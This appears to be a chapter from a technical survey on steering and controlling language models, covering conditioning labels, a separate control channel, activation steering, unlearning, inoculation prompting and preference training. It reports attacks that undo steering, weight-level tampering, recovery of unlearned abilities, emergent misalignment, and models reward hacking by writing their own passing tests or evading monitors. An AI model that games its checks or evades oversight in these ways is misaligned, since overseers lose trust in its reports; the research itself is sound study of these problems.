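In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a judgement of a text's quality, rather than its source, as the control signal. They trained each small model, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code in the standard style.

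For each task, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training data. The software put a "good" token in front of those that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest. When generating text, the model always starts from the "good" token. This is the decision transformer's method with only two possible returns. Labelling single sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

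A simpler plan would be to delete the bad text. However, a model can learn grammar and facts from an offensive sentence without learning to be offensive, and deletion throws that away. Korbak and colleagues compared the labels with deletion and three other methods:

- Ordinary training gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and training with labels gave 0.0011, about thirteen times lower.
- Deletion gave slightly better Python style than the labels did, but it reduced the models' general ability on two of the three tasks.
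- Models trained with labels matched ordinary ones on most tests of language ability. They were worse at writing programs that work.

The timing of the labels also mattered. Some models trained normally at first and saw labels only in the last half or last tenth of training. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 in the last tenth. It took ten rounds of improving hostile prompts to push the model labelled throughout to a level that a late-labelled model reached after one round. The prompts were still becoming more effective in the tenth round, so the labels made the model more resistant to them but did not make it safe.

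A post summarizing the paper, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, offers a possible explanation called the Fresh Start Hypothesis, the idea that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. According to the post, there is no strong evidence for it. The experiment can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because the late-labelled models were also trained on fewer labels in total, which might alone explain the difference.

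The post also argues that training with such labels is safer than training for the highest score, because a model that imitates the better examples of human writing is unlikely to learn to exploit flaws in the scorer, and its output stays varied.

As a control signal, though, the label has only two values, and the operator uses only one of them. The label's meaning is fixed before training, so anyone who later wants to control something else has to train a new model.

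### Why the writer of the text controls the source

*Steerable by Design*, published in November 2026, extends these labels to hundreds of properties and moves them out of the text. Castillo and colleagues start from the model that learned from Wikipedia and Reddit without labels, which averages its predictions over the possible sources f and weights each source by p(f | text). By Bayes' rule, that weight depends on how common the source is and how well the text fits it:

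p(f | text) ∝ p(f) × p(text | f)

Suppose 90% of the training text came from Wikipedia and the rest from Reddit, and a certain kind of casual sentence is five times as likely on Reddit. Before any text, the odds of Reddit are 1 to 9. After three casual sentences, if each counts as separate evidence, the odds are 5³ to 9, or a probability of about 93%. Suppose the operator then adds a line asking for an encyclopedic style, and such a line is 20 times as likely to appear with Wikipedia text as with Reddit text. The probability of Reddit falls to 41%, but one more casual sentence raises it to 78%.

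This model treats a written instruction as just more evidence about what kind of text it is processing, so whoever writes the rest of the text can outweigh the instruction by writing more. With an explicit label, the model doesn't have to infer the kind of text. But the codes in *CTRL* and the labels of Korbak and colleagues are tokens in the same sequence as the text, so the network has to learn to treat those few tokens differently from all the others.

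### Why a network learns to read the signal

A separate input is useless if the network ignores it. During pretraining, the network's loss is the average of −log p over the text that actually came next, so it measures how much the text surprised the network. Let C be the text so far, Y the next passage and F the signal for that passage. Castillo and colleagues prove that

expected loss = H(Y|C,F) + D

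where D measures how far the network's predictions are from the true probabilities and is never negative. The loss therefore can't fall below H(Y|C,F). A network that ignores the signal can't get below H(Y|C), because it has only the earlier text to go on. The difference between these two limits is the most that reading the signal can save:

H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F) = I(Y;F|C)

For example, if eight continuations are equally likely given the text so far, the lowest average loss the network can reach without the signal is 3 bits. If the signal narrows them to two equally likely continuations, that minimum falls by 2 bits to 1 bit. But if the text so far already narrows them to the same two, the signal doesn't lower the minimum, so training doesn't push the network to use it.

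The formula has the same form as the controllability score I(A;Z|S), with the training text in place of the policy's action. It measures how much information the signal Z gives about the training text when S is already known, though a network may learn less than that.

The saving also disappears in ordinary use. During training, the software computes the signal from the passage that comes next. That passage doesn't exist yet when the model is writing, so the model has to predict the signal from the text so far, C, and this prediction adds no information to C. So this training doesn't make the model better at predicting text, but it does give the operator a network whose output depends on an input the operator can set.

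### The 844 control units

Castillo and colleagues took the labels from a sparse autoencoder, because choosing them by hand would again fix their meaning too early. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to medical language or to mentions of debt. The autoencoder they used had 65,536 features and analysed the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

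Many of these features were too rare, too common or impossible to interpret. The researchers used a language model to filter them and kept 16,261. The model's classifications matched a manual check of 150 features about 80% of the time. The researchers then merged features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 control units, each with a plain-language description, which together combine 7,208 of the original features.

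The software cuts the training text into passages of 128 Gemma tokens and records which units are active in each. The signal for a passage lists some units that are strongly active and some that are not, on average about a dozen of each. The number of units listed varies at random so that the model learns to work with both short and long lists.

### The one-way encoder and the spliced documents

The resulting model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters. The signal enters through a separate encoder, which processes the control units, and every layer of the decoder, which generates the text, has access to the encoder's output. Nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so statements about the signal in the prompt cannot change how the encoder represents it.

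The text can still influence the signal indirectly, through the decoder's predictions. When nobody is steering, the decoder predicts the units for the next passage, and the encoder takes them as input. To steer, the operator blends these predictions with units for the desired topic. At full strength, the operator's units replace the predictions entirely, so the text no longer influences the signal this way.

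Ordinary documents don't teach a network to use the signal well, because a paragraph about bees usually follows another about bees, and the network can predict the topic without the signal. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and shuffled what came after the cuts. A paragraph about bees might then lead into one about mortgages, a change the network can predict only from the signal. At these cuts, the signal also lists units from the passage that originally followed as inactive, which indicates that the obvious continuation is wrong. In a smaller-scale test, this splicing made the model 12.2% more steerable at full strength, with no loss of fluency.

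After pretraining, the model learned from ordinary conversations and from about 361,000 others in which the reply had an unrelated theme. These taught it to follow the signal while answering a question.

### How strongly the signal steers

The main test used 100 topics not used in training, with ten unrelated questions for each. A good reply answers the question and includes the topic. When Mancelle-3B was steered towards loans and asked why Kobe beef is expensive, its reply described the cost as "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the topic, addressing the question and fluency.

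Operators can choose the units using either 144 examples with and without the topic or a one-sentence description. The table shows both methods, along with other models of similar size. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B were trained on more than 20 times as much text. "Extra training" means Pythia-2.8B was also trained on the themed conversations, with the theme stated in the prompt.

| Model and method | Topic | Question | Fluency |
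|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B, extra training and prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |

Mancelle-3B could be steered about as strongly as the prompted open models, since its small lead is within the margin of error, but it wrote less fluently. Pythia, which had no special pretraining, got the highest topic score. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours Pythia because it received the topic in the same form in training and in the test. Even so, strong steering evidently doesn't require labels in pretraining.

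The judge's scores are rough. Human raters gave the same topic score as the judge 60% of the time and agreed with one another 54% of the time.

The topic score also responds unevenly to the strength setting, which runs from 0 to 6. The score stays near 0.27 until the setting passes 2, reaches only 0.37 at 3, and then climbs to 1.31 at 6. An operator who wants only a slight emphasis on the topic therefore has a narrow range of settings to work with.

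Control signals written in words can fail when they involve negation. Given a description of a topic to avoid, the software selected units related to that topic and steered the model towards it. Reversing the units for the topic worked much better. Both approaches had a strong effect, but only the reversal had the intended one.

### When the prompt pushes against the signal

Castillo and colleagues next tried to undo the steering by adding text to the questions. On 50 topics, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its topic score with units from examples and 88% with units from descriptions. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which were given the topic in a prompt, kept 26% and 19%.

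Those two shares understate the loss. Unsteered replies from both models score nearly 0.3, because a judge sometimes finds the topic by chance. Under attack, the prompted models ended at 0.32 and 0.24, so practically nothing was left of the steering. Whether they did anything wrong is less clear. The topic and the opposing text both reached them as part of a prompt, and a model with no way to rank the two may reasonably follow the later one. (Deployed models face the same conflict when a document they read contains instructions.)

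The Pythia model with extra training was again harder to beat. It kept 85% of its score and ended at 1.41, above Mancelle-3B's 1.23. The separate channel had an advantage only under stronger attacks. One of these attacks defeated the steering on 21 of the 47 topics to which that Pythia model could be steered, and on 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B. In the harshest test of the input, Pythia's score fell to 0.56 and Mancelle-3B's to 1.06.

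This suggests that themed conversations are enough to make a model follow a signal, and that the separate channel helps it keep following the signal under pressure. But Pythia and Mancelle-3B also differ in their pretraining text and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the channel's effect.

### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

A smaller experiment removes most of those differences. Castillo and colleagues compared Mancelle-400M, which has 412 million parameters, with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same documents with the same recipe but no control signal.

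Mancelle-400M reached a topic score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with a prompt and 0.93 with a small set of extra weights trained separately for each topic. Activation steering raised its score to 1.43, but its fluency was 0.05, so the replies were no longer readable. A second ordinary model, with a decoder identical to Mancelle's but no encoder, gave similar results.

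After attacks through the input, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the larger ordinary model scored at most 0.83. However, the ordinary models kept about the same share of their original scores as Mancelle-400M did. The matched experiment is therefore good evidence that the channel makes steering stronger. It provides little evidence about whether the channel makes steering harder to disrupt, because steering in the ordinary models was so weak before the attacks.

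### What the channel costs, and where it is weak

Mancelle-3B was slightly worse than Pythia at general tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to their training data, which they used for nearly ten passes.

That explanation doesn't fit the smaller models. On an average of several tests, where 0 means random guessing, Mancelle-400M scored 0.154 and the ordinary model 0.221, although both had trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. An ordinary model with the same decoder as Mancelle-400M scored 0.213, so a smaller decoder doesn't explain the gap either. Splicing made little difference to these scores. Some of the gap probably comes from the conditioning itself, and the experiments don't show whether it shrinks as models grow.

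Labelling also takes a lot of computing, because every passage has to go through Gemma and the autoencoder. It took only 5–10% of the computing budget for Mancelle-3B, which was trained on the same data more than once. Castillo and colleagues estimate that for a model trained on each document once, labelling would need about half as much computing as the pretraining run.

The encoder protects the signal only against interference through text. Someone who can change the network's internal values can subtract the pattern associated with a topic. With examples of the topic available, this subtraction lowered Mancelle-3B's topic score by 39% while the replies kept at least 80% of their fluency. It lowered the prompted models' scores by only 10–16%. An ordinary prompt may be more robust against this kind of interference when anyone can download the model's weights.

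### Activation steering

Activation steering uses the same kind of internal change to control a model deliberately. It requires only access to a trained network and some examples, and it doesn't need a special architecture or labels in pretraining.

In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) traces the method to his earlier work on a narrower problem. In 2019, he and his colleagues looked for a vector that would make an unmodified language model produce a given sentence exactly. In 2022, they did the same with GPT-2, introduced the term "steering vector" and found that averages of such vectors could control sentiment. Adding the difference between the positive and negative averages turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty".

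The usual recipe today works directly on the model's internal values, as Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, describe. They collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property, such as cheerful and gloomy versions of the same remark. The model reads both, and the software records the values h at one layer. The steering vector v is the average difference, and during writing the software adds a multiple of it:

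v = average of (h_cheerful − h_gloomy)

h ← h + λv

If a certain value averages 2.0 on cheerful texts and 0.5 on gloomy ones, steering with λ = 2 adds 3 to it. A negative λ pushes towards gloom. λ can be varied continuously, but its effect can be uneven, as with the dial on Mancelle-3B. In Subramani's example, strengths of 0.5 and 1 left the sentence about desserts unchanged and 1.5 reversed it. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same at 1 and became "the taste is bitter and bitter" at 1.5.

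The choice of examples is part of the signal. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only which internal values the steering vector came from, and the success of the steering changed greatly across the three models tested.

### When steering becomes possible during pretraining

Two studies reached very different conclusions about when a model becomes steerable. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested versions of the model CrystalCoder saved during training. A steering vector for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger in response to a prompt well before that. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust started to work even later, and their results were still unclear at the end of training.

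*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) found usable vectors for traits such as malice and flattery within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, even though they were at an angle of roughly 70° to the vectors from the end of pretraining.

The studies by She and colleagues and by Moskvoretskii and colleagues differ in their methods as well as their models and traits. She and colleagues used the same steering strength for every version of a model. The typical size of a network's internal values changes a lot during pretraining, so one strength can be too weak for some versions and too strong for others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the vector to the size of the values in each version and built it only from texts in which the model had clearly expressed the trait. The late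 onset in CrystalCoder may therefore partly reflect a less sensitive test.

Both studies found that when steering starts to work depends on the trait. In OLMo-3, the vector for malice reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model steerable on one trait is steerable on another.

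### Activation steering compared with prompting

In most recent tests, a written prompt works at least as well as activation steering. Castillo and colleagues report that steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting on AxBench, the 2025 benchmark that supplied the topics for Mancelle-3B. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) says that activation steering still struggles to outperform prompts. Xu and colleagues found that steering becomes less effective as requests become more specific, but that it can match or even beat prompting on the broadest requests.

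Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompting in 13 models, which had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had to write article summaries with a given topic, sentiment or reading level. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about equal in large ones. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the summaries of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged −0.08 by default. A prompt for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27, and a steering vector with strength λ = 2 raised it to 0.79.

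However, strong steering damages the text. Beyond a strength of about 2, the models first invented facts that suited the requested sentiment and then repeated the same few words. Prompts had almost no effect on quality. Steering made summaries offensive only when it was strong enough to overcome the models' safety training, and by then the writing had usually broken down.

Braun and colleagues got the best results by combining a prompt with a moderate steering vector, which gave more control than either alone and damaged the text less than a strong vector. The combination could also produce offensive summaries without badly degrading the text, so it weakened the protection that safety training had given against steering alone.

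Other researchers are trying to make steering act more like a prompt. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* learns how a prompt changes the model's internal values and imitates this change with a vector whose strength varies from token to token. Its best versions compared well with strong steering methods, especially when the comparison included only coherent texts. A prompt enters only at the beginning but can still guide the text much later. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proposes prefix steering, which draws on this mechanism to preserve more of the model's abilities.

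## What does making a policy forget a behaviour add?

Training with labels leaves unwanted behaviour in the policy. Korbak and colleagues' models wrote inoffensive text after the "good" token, but they had also learned from the offensive sentences that followed the "bad" token in training. Forgetting, which researchers usually call unlearning, is meant to prevent any signal from eliciting the behaviour.

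Let b be a behaviour that nobody should get. Conditioning requires π(b|s,z) to be low for the signals an operator normally sends. Forgetting requires, in every situation s,

max over z of π(b|s,z) ≤ ε

The maximum covers all possible signals, including those nobody thought to test. The limit ε can't be exactly zero for a language model that samples its output, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

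Forgetting therefore removes some variety on purpose. If the obedient robot at the crossroads forgets how to go west and goes north instead, its channel capacity falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it stops when the operator signals west, it still has four distinct behaviours and a capacity of 2 bits. A language model that refuses a request resembles the robot that stops. Neither the stop nor the refusal shows whether another signal could still produce the behaviour.

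### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, describe their method as unlearning, but it combines ideas from the decision transformer and from control codes. It works in a cycle:

1. The language model continues a set of prompts, and an automatic scorer gives each continuation a reward. For toxicity, the scorer was Google's Perspective API.
2. The software sorts all the continuations collected so far by reward and divides them into equal bands. There were five for toxicity.
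3. Each band has its own token, from r₁ for the worst to r₅ for the best, and the software attaches this token to the prompt.
4. The model trains on continuations from all the bands, each with its token. A KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original model.
5. The model receives the top token and writes new continuations. These join the collection, and the cycle returns to the sorting step.

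For a prompt x and a continuation y from band k, training maximizes the average of

log p(y|x,r_k) − β Σ_t KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where p₀ gives the original model's probabilities for the token at position t, p gives the new model's, and β was 0.05. In ordinary use, the model always receives the top token.

The toxicity test sampled 25 continuations from GPT-2 Large for each of 10,000 prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On creative writing prompts from outside the training data, the chance fell from 61.0% to 1.8%. These results were strong for 2022, though GPT-2 Large was already a small model by then.

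Lu and colleagues also tried to stop a smaller GPT-2 from repeating itself. With ordinary training, 69% of the two-token sequences in its greedy output were repeats. Quark reduced this to 40%. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, reduced it to 24%, and the two methods together reduced it to 19%.

Quark works by conditioning because the kind of text the model writes still depends on the token. At every stage of training, toxicity was highest with the worst band's token and lowest with the best band's. Toxicity fell under all five tokens as training went on, however. The bands are relative, so the bottom band probably came to hold milder text as better continuations filled the collection.

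Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could erase the tokens for the bad bands before releasing a model, but acknowledge that this wouldn't fully solve the problem. Erasing a token removes one signal for toxic text and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Training on the top band alone lowered the chance of a toxic continuation further, from 3.5% to 1.4%. But the text became much less fluent, and its score for variety of two-word sequences dropped from 0.79 to 0.43.

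### Forget sets and retain sets

Unlearning in the stricter sense starts from two collections of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. A typical loss has a term for each:

loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The forget term might be −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to a token in the forget set, so minimizing the loss pushes p down. The retain term grows when the model gets worse at the retain set or its predictions there change. A small weight λ on the retain term risks damage to other abilities, while a large one can leave the forgetting incomplete.

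When someone asks a company to delete their data, the natural standard for success is a model that has never seen the data. Unlearning a behaviour has no such standard. A few dozen examples have to represent every instance of the behaviour, and *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes success hard even to define.

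They argue more broadly that developers should treat hard limits on what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment. They use "alignment" to mean making a model follow people's intentions and values, which depend on context. A request that is proper in a classroom may be harmful elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit applies in every context. Their example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, which a model should never give anyone.

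Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that these limits cause most of the performance loss from safety training. They cite models that refuse harmless requests, which they attribute to the safety guardrails. Their conjecture is hard to check because developers usually train for both goals at once. Separating the goals doesn't settle where the limits should be. Much dangerous knowledge has legitimate uses, and a model may be able to work out a forbidden fact from permitted ones.

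### Making an agent forget a place

*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, with the aim of protecting privacy. An agent that learned to navigate from street images may have memorized the location of a restricted area, and the owner of the data may want the agent to forget it. In the simplest test, an agent learned to reach a target on several grids with different obstacles, then had to forget one grid.

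Their main method has two steps. The agent wanders the unwanted grid at random while the software records what happens. Then the agent trains on those recordings with the loss

average over states in the forgotten grid of ‖Q′(s)‖ + average over other states of ‖Q′(s) − Q(s)‖

Q(s) lists the old agent's estimates of the future reward from each action in state s, Q′(s) lists the new agent's estimates, and ‖ ‖ is the largest absolute value in a list. The term for the forgotten grid pushes all the estimates there towards zero, so the agent has little basis for choosing one move over another. The other term keeps the estimates steady everywhere else.

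On the forgotten grid, the average number of steps to the target rose from 19.34 to 55.8, and the average reward fell from −44 to −273.5. Performance barely changed on most other grids but declined on a few. A second method avoided most of that decline by altering the unwanted grid, for example by adding fake obstacles, and letting the agent learn the wrong map.

Ye and colleagues also retrained an agent from scratch without the unwanted grid, which is the usual standard for deleting data. The retrained agent did almost as well on that grid as an agent that had trained there, because it had learned to avoid obstacles and find targets on the other grids. They therefore define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it.

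That definition suits privacy better than safety. An agent that has forgotten a restricted area can still enter it, and moves through it more or less at random, which makes the agent less predictable there. A robot needs to recognize a place to stay away from it, as the agents with regions to avoid had to.

### Do forgotten abilities come back?

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. Training a model to refuse, or to prefer acceptable answers, mostly suppresses the capability. Unlearning is meant to remove it, but several studies, the latest from 2025, found that unlearning often leaves traces of the old knowledge in the network. Further training can then bring the capability back, whether or not that is the goal.

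The condition at the start of this section applies to a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover further training, which produces a new policy. Even if no signal makes a policy show the behaviour, the policy could still relearn it quickly. A model that never had the behaviour can also learn it, so the fair comparison is between the training needed to restore the behaviour after forgetting and the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

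One defence is to simulate such attempts during unlearning and train the model to withstand them. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, this takes a lot of computation, and the resulting models often fail against attempts that differ only slightly from the simulated ones.

Another option is to keep the material out of the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues report that some researchers consider this important for building models that resist tampering. But it requires finding nearly every relevant document, and correcting a mistake means retraining the model. Filtering may also make a model harder to control, because a network that has seen little of a subject represents it poorly. A model may therefore need to know something about a behaviour to avoid it reliably.

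### Forgetting for a moment

*EEPO* (2025) makes a model forget a behaviour briefly, and the behaviour is meant to come back. The aim is to break a loop that tends to arise in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model samples one approach most often, is rewarded for it and then samples it even more, while other approaches that might work better disappear.

For each problem, a copy of the model writes four solutions. If the copy's entropy has fallen below a threshold, it takes one training step that makes those four solutions less likely. It then writes four more, and all eight go into the ordinary reinforcement learning update of the main model. The next round starts with a fresh copy, so the forgetting doesn't accumulate.

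The forgetting step uses the loss −log(1 − p), which is 2.30 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.11 for one with probability 0.1, so it mainly penalises tokens the model already tends to produce. Raising the temperature flattens all the probabilities but doesn't change which approach is most likely.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on four mathematics tests was 21.0 after ordinary training and 26.1 with *EEPO*. The best other method of encouraging exploration reached 23.9. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from one competition test, where the score rose from 30.3 to 45.0. On two of the four tests, rewarding entropy did slightly better than forgetting. *EEPO*'s relative gains over ordinary training were 33.0% for a small Llama model and 10.4% for Qwen3-8B.

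Making a policy forget a behaviour adds variety among the solutions to one problem, which is different from variety across signals. It could still help control indirectly, because a signal can only select a behaviour that the policy still produces, and the loop that *EEPO* interrupts removes alternatives.

### Confining a behaviour by asking for it

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach from unlearning. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model associates it with the request, and leaves the request out afterwards.

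In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits when trained in the ordinary way. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals.

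The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trained behaviour less surprising to the model. Suppose the probability of a Spanish answer to an English question is 0.1% by default and 90% after an instruction to answer in Spanish. The loss, −log₂ p, is then about 10 bits without the instruction and 0.15 bits with it. Because the instruction already makes the Spanish answer likely, training puts little pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

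Tan and colleagues taught a model two invented associations, answering in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that brought out a behaviour most strongly before training were the best at suppressing it afterwards. A developer can therefore compare many prompts with little compute before training. Some obvious candidates do poorly in this comparison. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused.

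Part of the effect may come from the presence of any fixed prompt in training, since whatever the model learns becomes tied to that prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that proposes this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues found no protective effect from a prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour.

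The most important application so far is to emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this general malice on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow habit and showed it without the prompt, because the prompt described only the broader trait.

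### How well the confinement holds

The behaviour remains in the model, and signals the developer did not intend can trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" could still make an inoculated model broadly malicious, although that sentence had not appeared in training and does not instruct the model to be malicious. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes later research which found that statements similar in form to the inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. A system prompt that forbids the behaviour might therefore trigger it.

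Several variants try to narrow the set of triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples to the training data. Other researchers replace the sentence with a special token that no user would type by chance, but nearby text can reactivate the behaviour in this case too.

Inoculation gives weaker results when the model learns from reward. The unwanted behaviour is then usually reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An inoculation prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes the request "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without any countermeasure cheated by writing its own test that a wrong solution would pass. It did this in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt, and inoculation reduced the cheating only partially and inconsistently. Anthropic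 has nevertheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

The difference may come from how the examples arise. When a model is trained on fixed examples, the prompt accounts for behaviour already in the data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, and a request to cheat can lead it to find cheats it would otherwise have missed, which then earn reward.

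### Confining first and erasing afterwards

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, combine the two approaches. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags attempts in which the model cheats. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from flagged attempts only by changing a designated set of extra weights, which the developer removes after training. The usual response, penalizing flagged attempts, can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

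The cheating apparently collected in the removable weights even when the monitor caught only some of it, so deleting those weights could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor could never detect. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors. If the result holds for larger models, deletion would avoid a weakness of inoculation, because no prompt can activate deleted weights. Someone could still train the model to cheat again.

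### Whether to erase or confine

Whether to confine a behaviour to a signal or erase it depends largely on who can send the signal. If only the operator can set it, as with a control input outside the text, confining the behaviour may be enough. For example, a publisher can turn on foul language in a novelist's writing assistant, while the operator of a customer service model built on the same network can leave it off. If anyone can type the signal, confinement works only as well as the model can distinguish the intended signal from everything that resembles it. Anyone who has the weights can try every signal and also retrain the model, which makes erasing the behaviour more attractive but harder to achieve.

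Confinement is easier to test than forgetting, because the developer has a limited set of approved signals and can measure how the policy behaves under each. The claim that no signal brings out a behaviour can't be tested this way, because even after 1,000 failed attempts to bring it out, a different kind of attempt might succeed.

Erasing a behaviour also does more harm when useful behaviours rely on the same abilities, as Korbak and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both found when they trained models without the worse text. The strongest candidates for erasure are therefore capabilities that are dangerous in every context and that few legitimate users would miss. Erasing behaviour that is acceptable in some settings removes an option the operator may need later.

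Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining filtered training data, changes to the weights and checks around the deployed system, because any one of them can fail. A check on a model's output can catch a behaviour that unlearning missed or that an unexpected prompt triggered. It offers no protection once people can run the model on their own computers, because they can leave the check out.

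## What does reinforcing preferred behaviour do to control?

Preference training, the third family of methods after conditioning and forgetting, makes a model more likely to behave in ways people prefer. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant.

It usually starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. People choose the better response in each pair, and a reward model learns to give that response the higher score. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The policy π then trains to maximize

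J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often gives responses that are very unlikely under π₀. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the policy to the pairs without a separate reward model.

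The best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π = π*. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, they point out, maximizing reward collapses the policy onto a few outputs.

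### What one fixed reward does to three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The formula gives these results:

| β | Response A (reward 1.0) | Response B (reward 0.9) | Response C (reward 0) | Entropy in bits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 | 0.870 |
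| 1 | 66% | 30% | 4% | 1.10 | 0.930 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 16% | under 0.001% | 0.62 | 0.984 |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.001% | 0.03 | 0.9997 |

At β = 0.1, training has removed the bad response and kept some of the good alternative. Lowering β to 0.02 nearly removes the alternative as well, but raises average reward by only 0.015. The policy becomes almost deterministic because, under the formula, a 0.1 lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02.

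*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 and applies the same reasoning to people who disagree. If 55% of raters prefer one of two responses, the reward model scores it higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the policy initially chose both equally often, after training it chooses the preferred response 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01. Training likewise makes the policy strongly favour one of two synonyms that readers like almost equally.

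Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that no response ends up with zero probability if the reference policy gave every response some chance. Response B still has some chance at β = 0.02, but a user would see it only about once in 300 requests. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the policy that maximises the objective is itself concentrated, so a better training algorithm would only bring the trained policy closer to collapse. They also show that responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β, so a correct but unusual solution to a mathematics problem stays unusual.

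### A reward that depends on the signal

A fixed reward gives the policy one peak. If the reward depends on a signal z as well as on the response, each signal can have a peak of its own:

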